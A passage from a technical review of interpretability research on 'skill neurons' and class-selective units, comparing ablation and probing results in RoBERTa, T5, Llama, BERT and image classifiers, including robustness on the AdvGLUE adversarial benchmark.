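These losses are smaller than those of Wang and colleagues. The comparison is not exact, because Yang and colleagues used a stronger kind of prompt that adds trained vectors at every layer, which gives the model more room to recover. Still, pruning by either of two very different rankings left a working model with a third of the parameters removed. Many different subsets of neurons would therefore probably be enough after retuning, which makes the pruning test weaker evidence that the most predictive 2% have a special role.

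### Larger models and other kinds of task

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, RoBERTa-base, on English classification tasks, and that they studied only feed-forward neurons. RoBERTa-base is also small by 2026 standards. Two later papers apply versions of the method to larger models that generate text, but neither repeats the noise experiment.

Some of the original group extended the search to text generation. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 20-token soft prompts on the 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5. The earlier method compares a neuron with a yes-or-no label, but they correlated its activation with any number attached to the example, such as the model's loss. On multiple-choice multiplication problems, they found a neuron whose lowest activations fell on questions where the last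 digit alone identifies the right answer, a shortcut nobody had labelled in the data. They describe the evidence as correlational and leave the question of cause to future work. They ran no ablations on these neurons, so it is unknown whether Qwen depends on this one when it takes the shortcut.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested neurons in larger models on a wider set of tasks. Following the earlier method, they built probes from neuron activations and compared them with the models' own answers in four models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On PAWS, where the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, Llama 3.1 answered at chance, 50.0%, while the activation probe reached 86.0%. The gap was smaller on CSQA, a test of common sense, where the model scored 67.4% and the probe 73.3%. The PAWS result clearly shows that neurons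 can carry label information that the model's answers do not reflect. Ablating those neurons could hardly lower an accuracy already at chance, so an ablation curve would not show how predictive they are. The prompts were ordinary instructions, and a soft prompt might have led the model to use the information, as it did for RoBERTa on MNLI.

The same paper also introduces a gradient-based score for how strongly a change in a neuron's activation affects the probability of an answer. Neurons with high scores stayed useful when the researchers changed the instructions or worked examples in the prompt, but much less so when they changed the words that stand for the answers. RoBERTa's skill neurons, by contrast, were consistent across random label words, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The scoring method probably explains the difference, because a gradient towards a particular answer word depends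 on that word and an activation doesn't have to.

To test how unusual the best neurons are, the researchers ranked all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama 2 7B by this score, divided the list into consecutive groups of 64, and built a separate classifier from each group. Accuracy declined only gradually down the list, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing.

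## Whether class-selective units matter, in image classifiers and in RoBERTa

Wang and colleagues took the selectivity index, whose ranking of neurons did no better than chance in RoBERTa, from a dispute over image classifiers that began in 2018. The dispute was about whether a trained network depends on units that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as cats' faces. Researchers had collected many examples of such units and often took them to explain how a network recognises that thing.

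### The index and the first result

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, defined the class selectivity of a unit as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. Their networks used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the index runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a unit with the same average activation on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one class.

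The index can be low even when a unit carries a lot of information about the class. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on five of ten equally common classes and 0 on the other five. Knowing its activation halves the number of possible classes, yet μ_rest is 4/9 and the index is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class.

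They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer convolutional network on ImageNet. In a convolutional network, a unit is one filter's responses at every position in the image. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the effect on the test loss. If the networks relied more on selective units, zeroing units with a higher selectivity index should have raised the loss more.

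Removing more class-selective units did not do more damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. On ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the others, and using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

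### Overall accuracy and accuracy on one class

That experiment measured the average damage over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured it for each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to classify photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered the network's accuracy over all classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

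Each class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. Youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute 38/365, or 0.10 points, about half of the total. If removing a unit took one class from 100% to zero and affected nothing else, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points.

Removing other units did more damage. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and more than half the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most.

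The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look large partly by chance, so a control is needed. Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's activations at random, set one coordinate of the rotated version to zero, and rotated back. Removing a real unit did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing one of these random directions, so the specialisation belongs to the units. A unit's selectivity only roughly predicts which class its removal will hurt most. A classifier given each unit's selectivity for every class named the correct class in 38% of cases, which is far above chance with 365 classes but wrong for most units.

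Removing several units at once did much more harm. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss hurt that class most. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by over 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter test, ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on held-out ones, in a 512-unit layer of another place classifier, VGG-16. Removing the four most important units for ski resorts reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

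The units in both of these experiments were chosen by the damage their removal causes. The experiments show that a class can depend on a few units, but they don't test whether selectivity identifies those units.

### Pooling layers and removing many units

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested rankings of this kind by removing growing numbers of neurons from small fully connected networks. They ranked neurons by mutual information with the class, among other scores. When they ranked all the neurons together, removing the least informative ones first did more harm than removing random ones, in line with the earlier negative result. When they ranked each layer separately, the effect generally reversed, and removing the most informative neurons did the most harm.

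The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group changes direction when the groups are pooled. Neurons in the deeper layers were individually more informative about the class, but many were redundant. The deeper layers could not work without the first-layer neurons, although those neurons carried little information individually. Removing neurons from least to most informative across the whole network therefore starts in the first layer, where removals do the most harm. The within-layer pattern was clear in networks with ReLU and weak in networks with other common designs. Simpson's paradox can't explain all of the CIFAR-10 result, because the correlation there was negative even within the early layers.

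Whether class-selective units matter may also depend on when they are ablated. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that these units matter most to image networks in the first epochs of training, except in the last part of the network, where they remain important throughout training.

### Networks trained to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that ablation is limited because it removes a unit from a network that was trained with the unit in place, and because redundancy can hide the importance of a signal. They therefore changed the training, subtracting α times the average selectivity index of all units from the loss. A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them.

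In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 reduced its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, selectivity could be cut by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting. In principle, a network could reduce the penalty by spreading each class signal over a combination of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity and found that these became less selective too.

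This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need to learn class-selective units. But ordinary networks do learn them and may rely on them, as the bed unit in AlexNet suggests some do. A frozen language model has finished training, so the only question is whether it relies on the selective units it has learned.

### Units that a linear classifier can read

Wang and colleagues find skill neurons by how well the label can be read from them, so work on the link between readability and importance is especially relevant. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared the two in four image classifiers. For a given class and layer, they sorted units into a grid of 16 equal-sized cells by selectivity (here the difference between a unit's mean activation on the class and on other classes) and by average activation over all images. For each cell, they trained a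 linear probe to recognise the class from its units alone. Separately, they set the cell's units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked guesses.

The probes did best on the most selective groups of units, including groups that are more active on other classes than on the target. Zeroing did the most harm in the group that was both highly selective and highly active. For bookcases in one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. Zeroing the units that favour other classes did not affect the network's recognition of the target, although a probe could identify the target well from them.

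The choice of ablation partly explains this. Setting a unit to zero changes it by the size of its activation, so zeroing a unit that is nearly inactive on pictures of bookcases barely changes it on those pictures. A probe can still use that low activation to recognize bookcases. Replacing the activation with its mean over all images would change it more, so high activation might matter less under mean ablation.

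### Why the index fails in RoBERTa

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ask why they found label-tracking neurons to be important when Morcos and colleagues had not. They repeated their noise experiment with the neurons ranked by the selectivity index instead of by predictivity. The top neurons were then no more important than random ones, as in the image networks. They conclude that, apart from the experimental set-ups, the two studies differ mainly in how they define selectivity.

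The two scores can disagree completely. Take ten film reviews and two neurons with the following activations.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Five positive reviews | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1.1 on each |
| Five negative reviews | 0 on each | 0.9 on each |
| Class means | 1.0 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Selectivity index | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Predictivity | 60% | 100% |

Neuron A has the highest possible index because it is never active on a negative review. But it is also inactive on four of the five positive reviews, so a threshold at its mean of 0.5 classifies only six reviews correctly. Neuron B is always active, and the gap between its class means is small compared with their sum, so its index is low. But its activations on positive and negative reviews don't overlap, so a threshold at 1.0 classifies every review correctly. The index depends only on the ratio of the class means, while predictivity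 depends on how consistently the neuron separates individual examples. Even a model that relied on neuron A could get little of its accuracy from it, so disabling many such neurons might well do no more harm than disabling random ones.

RoBERTa adds a second problem because its neurons use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative (down to about −0.17). If a neuron's class means are 0.06 and −0.05, the index is 0.11/0.01 = 11, far outside its intended range. If the means are −0.02 and −0.10, it is 0.08/(−0.12), or −0.67, even if the neuron separates the classes perfectly. The top of the ranking may therefore consist mostly of neurons whose class means nearly cancel. *Feature contamination* (2024), a study of image models, avoids this problem by using absolute values in the denominator, but Wang and colleagues mention no such correction.

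The definition is probably not the whole explanation. Mutual information, unlike the index, measures how consistently a unit separates classes, and Morcos and colleagues found that it predicted importance no better. The RoBERTa experiment also differs in disabling hundreds of neurons together and using tasks with two or three labels. With two equally common labels, a 20-point loss on one lowers overall accuracy by 10 points, so averaging hides much less than it did for the bed unit. Wang and colleagues didn't try predictivity on an image network or disable RoBERTa's neurons one by one, so their result doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

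### Later tests on language models

Newer evidence suggests that the single-unit experiments are a poor guide to language models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranks neurons and groups of neurons by the damage from ablating them, using two separate halves of the same data, and compares the two rankings. The rank correlation was close to chance for single neurons (0.059), but it was 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. In 90% of cases, the summed effects of ablating a group's neurons separately also had the opposite sign from the effect of ablating them together. In a language model, a weak correlation between selectivity and single-neuron damage, like the one on MNIST, could therefore be mostly measurement noise.

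The method of choosing neurons still matters a great deal. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), deactivating just 28 neurons, about 0.006% of the model, reduced performance by 17.8% when they were the neurons whose impact differed most between examples of the target task and random inputs. Deactivating 28 neurons chosen by average impact, or at random, had almost no effect. The ranking method can also change which effects appear. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares neurons for Chinese and English. When neurons were ranked by gradient times activation, only the Chinese neurons could be located reliably. When they were ranked by activation size, the English neurons passed the test in seven of nine models, and the Chinese neurons failed in two.

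Selective neurons may also matter less in larger models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studies neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as "match". In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating matched groups of other neurons. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. The absolute effects were small in all the models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of these shared neurons grew only about three to five times for every tenfold increase in total neurons, though they became more selective. The top 2% of neurons may therefore be a different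 mixture in a larger model than in RoBERTa.

The lesson about separate classes carries over even to tasks with two labels. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) tests models that detect cognitive impairment from speech. In Kimi-Audio, ablating 0.5% of the neurons changed the answer to "impaired" for 88% of the unimpaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly. Ablating random neurons did this for 16%. This was the strongest case, and only 7 of the 24 sets of neurons tested had clearly more effect than random ones on both main measures. Overall accuracy would understate such a shift, because a model that classifies more speakers as impaired also classifies more of the impaired speakers correctly.

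*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper, describes a more demanding test of whether selective neurons matter. If they do, ablating neurons selective for a feature should lower accuracy on examples that contain the feature, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The test then compares this drop with the drop from removing a combination of neurons that represents the same feature. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy and disable only individual neurons, so neither part of this test has been carried out on RoBERTa.

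## Zeroing skill neurons in T5 and on adversarial text

Ackermann and Ohmer (LREC-COLING 2024) repeated the RoBERTa experiment and extended it to T5. Their curves for ordinary text agree with the original ones. On adversarial text, which attackers have edited to make models fail, RoBERTa's most predictive neurons were no longer the ones it depended on.

### Two models and eight tasks

T5-base has 223 million parameters and consists of an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons. Ackermann and Ohmer scored only the encoder's neurons, because the soft prompt enters the model there and the decoder has no activations at the prompt tokens. Their curves therefore cover 36,864 of T5-base's 73,728 feed-forward neurons, the same number as RoBERTa-base has in total.

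The experiments used eight tasks with two labels each. Two are paraphrase tasks, including QQP, in which the model judges whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Three are sentiment tasks (SST-2, IMDB and Movie Rationales), two involve ethical judgements, and one is QNLI. The experiments left out a ninth task, RTE, because tuned prompts reached only 55% to 60% accuracy on it.

For each task and model, they used five prompts of 100 vectors, one from an earlier project and four they trained with different random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 59.1% for T5 on one of the ethics tasks to 98.7% for RoBERTa on SST-2. The RoBERTa result looks too high, since Wang and colleagues reached 91.8% with the same model and task.

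Ackermann and Ohmer scored neurons with the same predictivity formula as the original study. The best neurons were about as accurate as the model itself in RoBERTa, and equally or slightly less accurate in T5. In both models, the highly predictive neurons were few and mostly in the upper layers.

### Why they zeroed the neurons

Ackermann and Ohmer zeroed the neurons because T5's activations are so much larger that the same noise could not be used for both models. Wilam (2026) notes in *Calibrated concept profiles* that scales also differ within a single model, where one neuron may vary by tenths and another by tens, and therefore measures each neuron's response in units of its own spread on ordinary input. Ackermann and Ohmer could have scaled their noise the same way instead of zeroing.

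Zeroing removes a neuron's whole signal, however large it is. It also suits these models because an inactive neuron outputs zero in T5, which uses ReLU, and close to zero in RoBERTa. Zeroing can still spoof a signal, though. If a neuron is active on negative reviews and inactive on positive ones, zeroing it sends later layers the signal for a positive review every time.

Ackermann and Ohmer set the most predictive 1% to 15% of neurons to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random neurons. Zeroing skill neurons reduced accuracy more than zeroing random ones in both models and on all eight tasks, and accuracy tended to fall further as the share grew. They published these results as curves, without a table of values. So the main result from RoBERTa does not depend on using noise, and it also holds in a model with a different architecture.

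Zeroing skill neurons harmed RoBERTa more than T5. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that T5 may encode more redundant information, citing evidence that compressing a transformer's encoder output considerably before passing it to the decoder reduces performance only slightly. They also suggest that T5's most predictive neurons may be in the decoder, which they could not examine with their method. Both explanations are conjectures, and testing the second would require a way to score decoder neurons.

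### Sparse activations and the random baseline

Zeroing random neurons hardly affected T5, but it sometimes lowered RoBERTa's accuracy a lot. Ackermann and Ohmer attribute this to sparsity, meaning that most of T5's neurons are inactive at any moment. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that on average only about 3% of the activations in T5-Base are non-zero. In the first encoder layer, about 93.5% of neurons are active on less than 10% of tokens, although every neuron is active on some.

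If 3% of the T5 encoder's neurons (about 1,106) are active on a token, zeroing a random 15% of the encoder (5,530 neurons) changes only about 166 neurons, because the rest are already at zero. In RoBERTa, the same ablation would change nearly all 5,530, though many only slightly.

This explains why so few activations change in T5, but not fully why the damage is small. A random 15% of all neurons includes about 15% of the active ones, so zeroing them shrinks the combined contribution of a layer's neurons by about 15% on average, whether the layer is sparse or dense. T5 must also tolerate this loss better than RoBERTa does, perhaps because of the redundancy that Ackermann and Ohmer suspect.

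Sparsity is a bigger problem for the comparison between skill neurons and random ones. A T5 neuron with 90% predictivity on a task with equally common labels must have an activation above its mean on 40% to 60% of the examples. Because the mean of a ReLU neuron is never negative, the neuron must be active on at least 40% of the examples at that prompt token. Few T5 neurons are active that often on ordinary text. Ranking by predictivity therefore also selects for activity, and the top 5,530 neurons could include most of the 1,106 or so that are active at a given moment. Zeroing them would then remove much of what the encoder computes, including computation unrelated to the label.

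The gap between the two T5 curves thus combines the loss of label information with a general loss of activity, and nobody knows how much each contributes. Comparing the results with those for other tasks' rankings, as the original study did, could partly separate the two effects, but Ackermann and Ohmer published no curves for unrelated tasks.

Later studies match random units to the chosen ones more closely. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares ablating 26 features linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B with ablating three random sets of 26 that were active about as often and as strongly. A second network extracted these features from the model's activations. Only ablating the chosen features reduced self-correction. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a control for neurons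 that respond to one language. Each random neuron was shifted by as many of its own standard deviations as the chosen neurons had moved, with the same number of neurons in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this did about 1% of the damage caused by shifting the chosen neurons. A control of either kind for T5 would show how much of the gap between its curves is due to activity alone.

### Accuracy on adversarial text

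Ackermann and Ohmer used adversarial data from AdvGLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built in *Adversarial GLUE* by applying 14 attack methods to standard tasks. Some methods swap words for synonyms or insert typing errors, and others rephrase a sentence or add distracting text. In one example, changing "bubble" to "bybble" in a film review turned a model's answer from positive to negative. The automatic attacks searched for edits that fooled BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models, and the benchmark kept those that also fooled the others. Five people then checked each remaining edit, which stayed in only if at least four agreed on the original label. The examples with distracting text and those from earlier human-made test sets, about a third of the benchmark, skipped both filters.

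Ackermann and Ohmer tested the prompts they had tuned on ordinary text, without retuning. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five prompts.

| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

RoBERTa scores below chance on all three adversarial sets, partly because about two thirds of the benchmark consists of edits that had already fooled models of RoBERTa's family. Nobody searched for examples that fool T5, and Ackermann and Ohmer think this is probably why T5 does better. T5 scores 59.2% on the adversarial version of QQP, about the same as it would by always giving the more common label, which makes up 59% of the examples.

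Ackermann and Ohmer conclude that prompt tuning is no more robust than training all of a model's weights. AdvGLUE's own results for larger, fully trained models are 57.1%, 52.5% and 58.5% for RoBERTa on the three tasks in the table, and 63.0%, 57.6% and 60.6% for T5. The comparison is loose because those scores come from the benchmark's hidden test set, while Ackermann and Ohmer could use only the small public part because they needed the activations.

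### Whether the same neurons matter

They scored every neuron again on the adversarial examples, keeping the tuned prompts and the baselines from ordinary text. In T5, the rank correlation between ordinary and adversarial predictivity ranged from 0.57 to 0.84 across the three tasks. In RoBERTa, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.07, so the neurons that best separate positive from negative reviews are no more likely than others to separate the adversarially edited reviews.

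T5's neuron rankings correlate highly even between unrelated tasks. Ackermann and Ohmer again point to sparsity, since neurons that are always inactive rank low on every task. After they rescaled the correlations to account for this, T5's rankings on ordinary and adversarial text still matched much better than RoBERTa's. The rescaling may not remove the whole effect, because each adversarial set shares its prompt with its ordinary counterpart, while different tasks have different prompts. If the prompt largely determines which T5 neurons are inactive at the prompt tokens, the same neurons will rank low on both sets, raising the correlation for reasons unrelated to sentiment or paraphrase.

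To test whether the models depend on the shared neurons, Ackermann and Ohmer zeroed the skill neurons from ordinary text and measured accuracy on adversarial text, then did the reverse. In T5, both ablations lowered accuracy more than zeroing random neurons did. In RoBERTa, they lowered it no more than zeroing random neurons, and sometimes less. RoBERTa's results on adversarial text are hard to interpret because accuracy is below chance before any neurons are zeroed. The reverse test is more informative because accuracy on ordinary QQP starts at 87.1%. Zeroing the neurons that best predict the adversarial QQP labels lowers that accuracy no more than zeroing random ones.

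Ackermann and Ohmer propose that a model may be robust when it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial text. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two models and a benchmark built largely to fool one of them. T5's results on SST-2 show that consistent skill neurons are not enough for robustness. Its neuron rankings on ordinary and adversarial text are strongly correlated there too, yet its accuracy on the adversarial reviews is 45.4%, practically the same as RoBERTa's.

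### Neurons that beat the model

On the adversarial sets, almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. If these scores are real, they are strong evidence that a predictive neuron may go unused. A flat ablation curve is weaker evidence, because the model may use the neuron's information but get it from other neurons when that one is missing. Redundancy can't explain wrong answers the model gives with nothing ablated. If RoBERTa is right on 45% of the adversarial QNLI examples and one of its neurons on 65%, the two must disagree on at least a fifth of the examples, so the model is not following the neuron.

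The scores are less solid than the argument. Predictivity can't fall below 50%, because the formula reverses a neuron's prediction whenever that improves it. Four of the six adversarial accuracies in the table are below 50%, so every neuron automatically beats the model in those cases. Ackermann and Ohmer noticed this and checked the neurons' plain accuracy, without the reversal, and the best neurons still beat the model. The check can't cover QNLI, though, because they describe its neurons as exclusively inhibitory, which puts plain accuracy below 50%, and T5 scores 60.1% on that task.

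Chance can also inflate the neurons' scores. The public part of AdvGLUE is about a tenth of the benchmark, so each set has only on the order of a hundred examples. With 100 examples, random guessing has a standard error of 5 points. A neuron's score on one prompt is its best result over 100 tokens, in either direction. If the tokens gave independent results, a neuron with no information would score about 64% on average, and averaging over five prompts would not lower that. Activations at different tokens are probably correlated, but even with only ten independent results, the average would be about 59%. T5's accuracy on the two sets where it does best is 59% to 60%, so chance alone could lift a large share of its neurons to that level.

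High predictivity on adversarial text can come from a neuron that causes the model's mistakes. On adversarial QQP, a neuron that always matches RoBERTa's answer is right 37.2% of the time, which gives it a predictivity of 62.8%. A neuron that always takes the opposite value has a plain accuracy of 62.8%, so the check on plain accuracy would not catch it. RoBERTa's near-zero correlations are some evidence against this explanation, because such neurons should also rank highly on ordinary text. But the correlations would also be near zero if the adversarial scores are mostly luck. Fixing each neuron's direction on ordinary text, as Ackermann and Ohmer did with their baseline, would have removed this uncertainty.

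The PAWS result for Llama 3.1, where a probe on the neurons far outscored the model, which performed at chance, is a cleaner example because none of its 1,000 test examples were used to choose the neurons. Together, the two results make it likely that models sometimes fail to use what their neurons encode, although the adversarial experiment is too small to show how often this happens in RoBERTa.

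### Decoder-only models

Most current language models have only a decoder, in which each token receives information from earlier tokens but not later ones. A soft prompt placed before the text, as in RoBERTa, would have the same activations for every input and so couldn't predict anything. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore put the prompt after the instruction in their 2025 extension of the method, so that its activations can depend on the whole input. Each neuron's score is the highest correlation, across the prompt tokens, between its activation and a label or the model's loss.

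Zhao, Wang and colleagues used HANS, a set of inference problems that exposes shallow shortcuts, to look for neurons in Qwen 1.5 that track whether a problem is of the "lexical overlap" type. Most neurons had correlations close to zero, and the ten strongest were above 0.43. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so these neurons are much weaker indicators than RoBERTa's best skill neurons. As with the multiplication shortcut, the researchers did not ablate these neurons.

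The 2024 work by Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga comes closer to a causal test. They changed the activations of random neurons in steps of 0.2, up to 10 in either direction, and recorded the probability of the correct answer to factual questions. For changes within ±2, the probability moved in nearly a straight line for over 90% of neurons in six of the seven models they tested, and for 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. They call the slope the neuron empirical gradient. Measuring it directly is slow, so they estimate it by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. In Llama 2 7B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured slopes.

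Their probe computes each neuron's gradient towards every possible answer. During training, it keeps the neurons whose gradient is most consistently the highest or the lowest for the correct answer. These neurons then vote on the answers to new questions. On a test of detecting made-up statements in dialogues, the probe scored 75.1% with Llama 2 7B, while the model alone scored 49.9%, which is chance. The probe needed no more than 256 neurons for most of the 22 tasks.

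The gradients could in principle predict an ablation curve. Zeroing a neuron with activation a should change the answer's probability by about −a times the neuron's gradient, and the effects of several neurons should roughly add up. When the researchers shifted 4,096 neurons at once by up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still at least 0.7. The correlation fell with larger shifts, such as those needed to zero strongly active neurons. The researchers changed activations only on factual questions and never disabled the skill neurons their probe found, so the prediction is untested for those neurons.

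*Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) reports zeroing task-specific neurons in two decoder-only models, Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1, on both classification and text generation. It also reports training only those neurons while the rest of the model stayed frozen. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories such as noun and verb, or 1.1% of the neurons in a 32-layer decoder-only model. This changed the category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. A changed category is not always an error, because a sentence can often continue with either a noun or an adjective, so these figures can't be compared directly with the drops in accuracy for RoBERTa and T5.

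## Grammatical neurons in BERT and the gap between encoded and used information

Research on Llama's noun and verb neurons follows earlier work on smaller models. Grammar suits the study of single neurons because annotated text supplies a label for every word, such as its part of speech, tense or gender. In most of this work, "neuron" means one dimension of a representation. The usual method is to train a probe to predict these labels from a layer's output vectors, then rank the neurons by how much they help the probe. The model may not rely on the neurons that rank highest, and experiments on BERT give mixed results on whether it does.

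### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed the method on LSTM networks, some of which they trained to translate and others to predict the next word. The part of the translation model that reads the source sentence has 2,000 neurons. They ran 20,000 sentences through it, recorded every neuron's activation on every word, and trained a linear classifier to predict each word's grammatical tag. The classifier minimises

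−Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

P(lᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct tag of word i, and θ contains one weight for each pair of a neuron and a tag. The next term, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights to zero, so the probe uses fewer neurons. The last term, the sum of the squared weights, spreads weight among neurons that carry the same signal, whereas the absolute penalty alone might keep one and drop the rest. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001, which lowered English part-of-speech tagging accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%.

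They then use the weights to rank the neurons. For each tag, they sort the neurons by absolute weight and select the top ones that together hold 1% of the tag's total weight. They raise this percentage step by step, each time adding the neurons newly selected for any tag to the end of the ranking. A neuron that matters for only one rare tag can therefore rank high.

Some of the top neurons are easy to interpret. One responds to the names of months and another to negations such as "no" and "neither". A neuron for verbs is strongly positive on "Supports" and strongly negative on "misappropriated", so its sign distinguishes a present-tense form from a past one. Zero is the middle of its range, as it is for gated neurons.

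### Removing neurons from the probe or from the model

One way to test the ranking is to remove neurons from the probe's input without changing the translation model. The table gives the probe's percent accuracy on English part-of-speech tags when it receives only some of the neurons. In the middle column, the probe keeps its original weights and the missing neurons are set to zero. In the last column, Dalvi and colleagues trained a new probe on the remaining neurons.

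| Neurons kept | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

The top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by 54 points with the old probe, but by 8.5 points with a new one. Most of the difference in the middle column therefore comes from the old probe relying on neurons that were removed, and the lowest-ranked neurons still hold most of the information.

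Random guessing is also too weak a baseline for these accuracies. Giving every word its most frequent tag, regardless of context, scores 91.6%. The full probe beats this baseline by only 1.9 points, and the new probe on the top 20% of neurons falls slightly below it. A probe could therefore get most of its accuracy by recognising words.

The other test zeroes neurons in the translation model itself and measures translation quality with BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with human translations. For comparison, Dalvi and colleagues built a second ranking that uses no grammatical labels. They trained three translation models on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, on the theory that independently trained networks share the neurons that matter most. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in this ranking lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while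 zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5.

In the English–French model, zeroing neurons by the grammatical ranking did less damage than zeroing them from the top of the cross-model ranking, and more than zeroing them from the bottom. Dalvi and colleagues expected this, because translating a sentence takes much more than knowing its parts of speech. But the comparison doesn't include a random order. The bottom of the cross-model ranking contains the neurons that matter least, so doing more damage than zeroing those doesn't show that grammatical neurons matter more than average ones.

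### Four hundred dimensions of BERT

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* applies the probe-based ranking to frozen transformers. For each word, the probe receives 9,984 dimensions from BERT-base, 768 from the embedding layer and 768 from each of the 12 transformer layers. The paper tests four tagging tasks: parts of speech, semantic tags such as "location" or "event", chunking (whether a word begins or continues a short phrase) and CCG supertagging (a detailed label for each word's role in the sentence's structure). The table gives the original probe's accuracy when all but 20% of the dimensions are set to zero.

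| Task | All | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 |
| CCG supertagging | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 |

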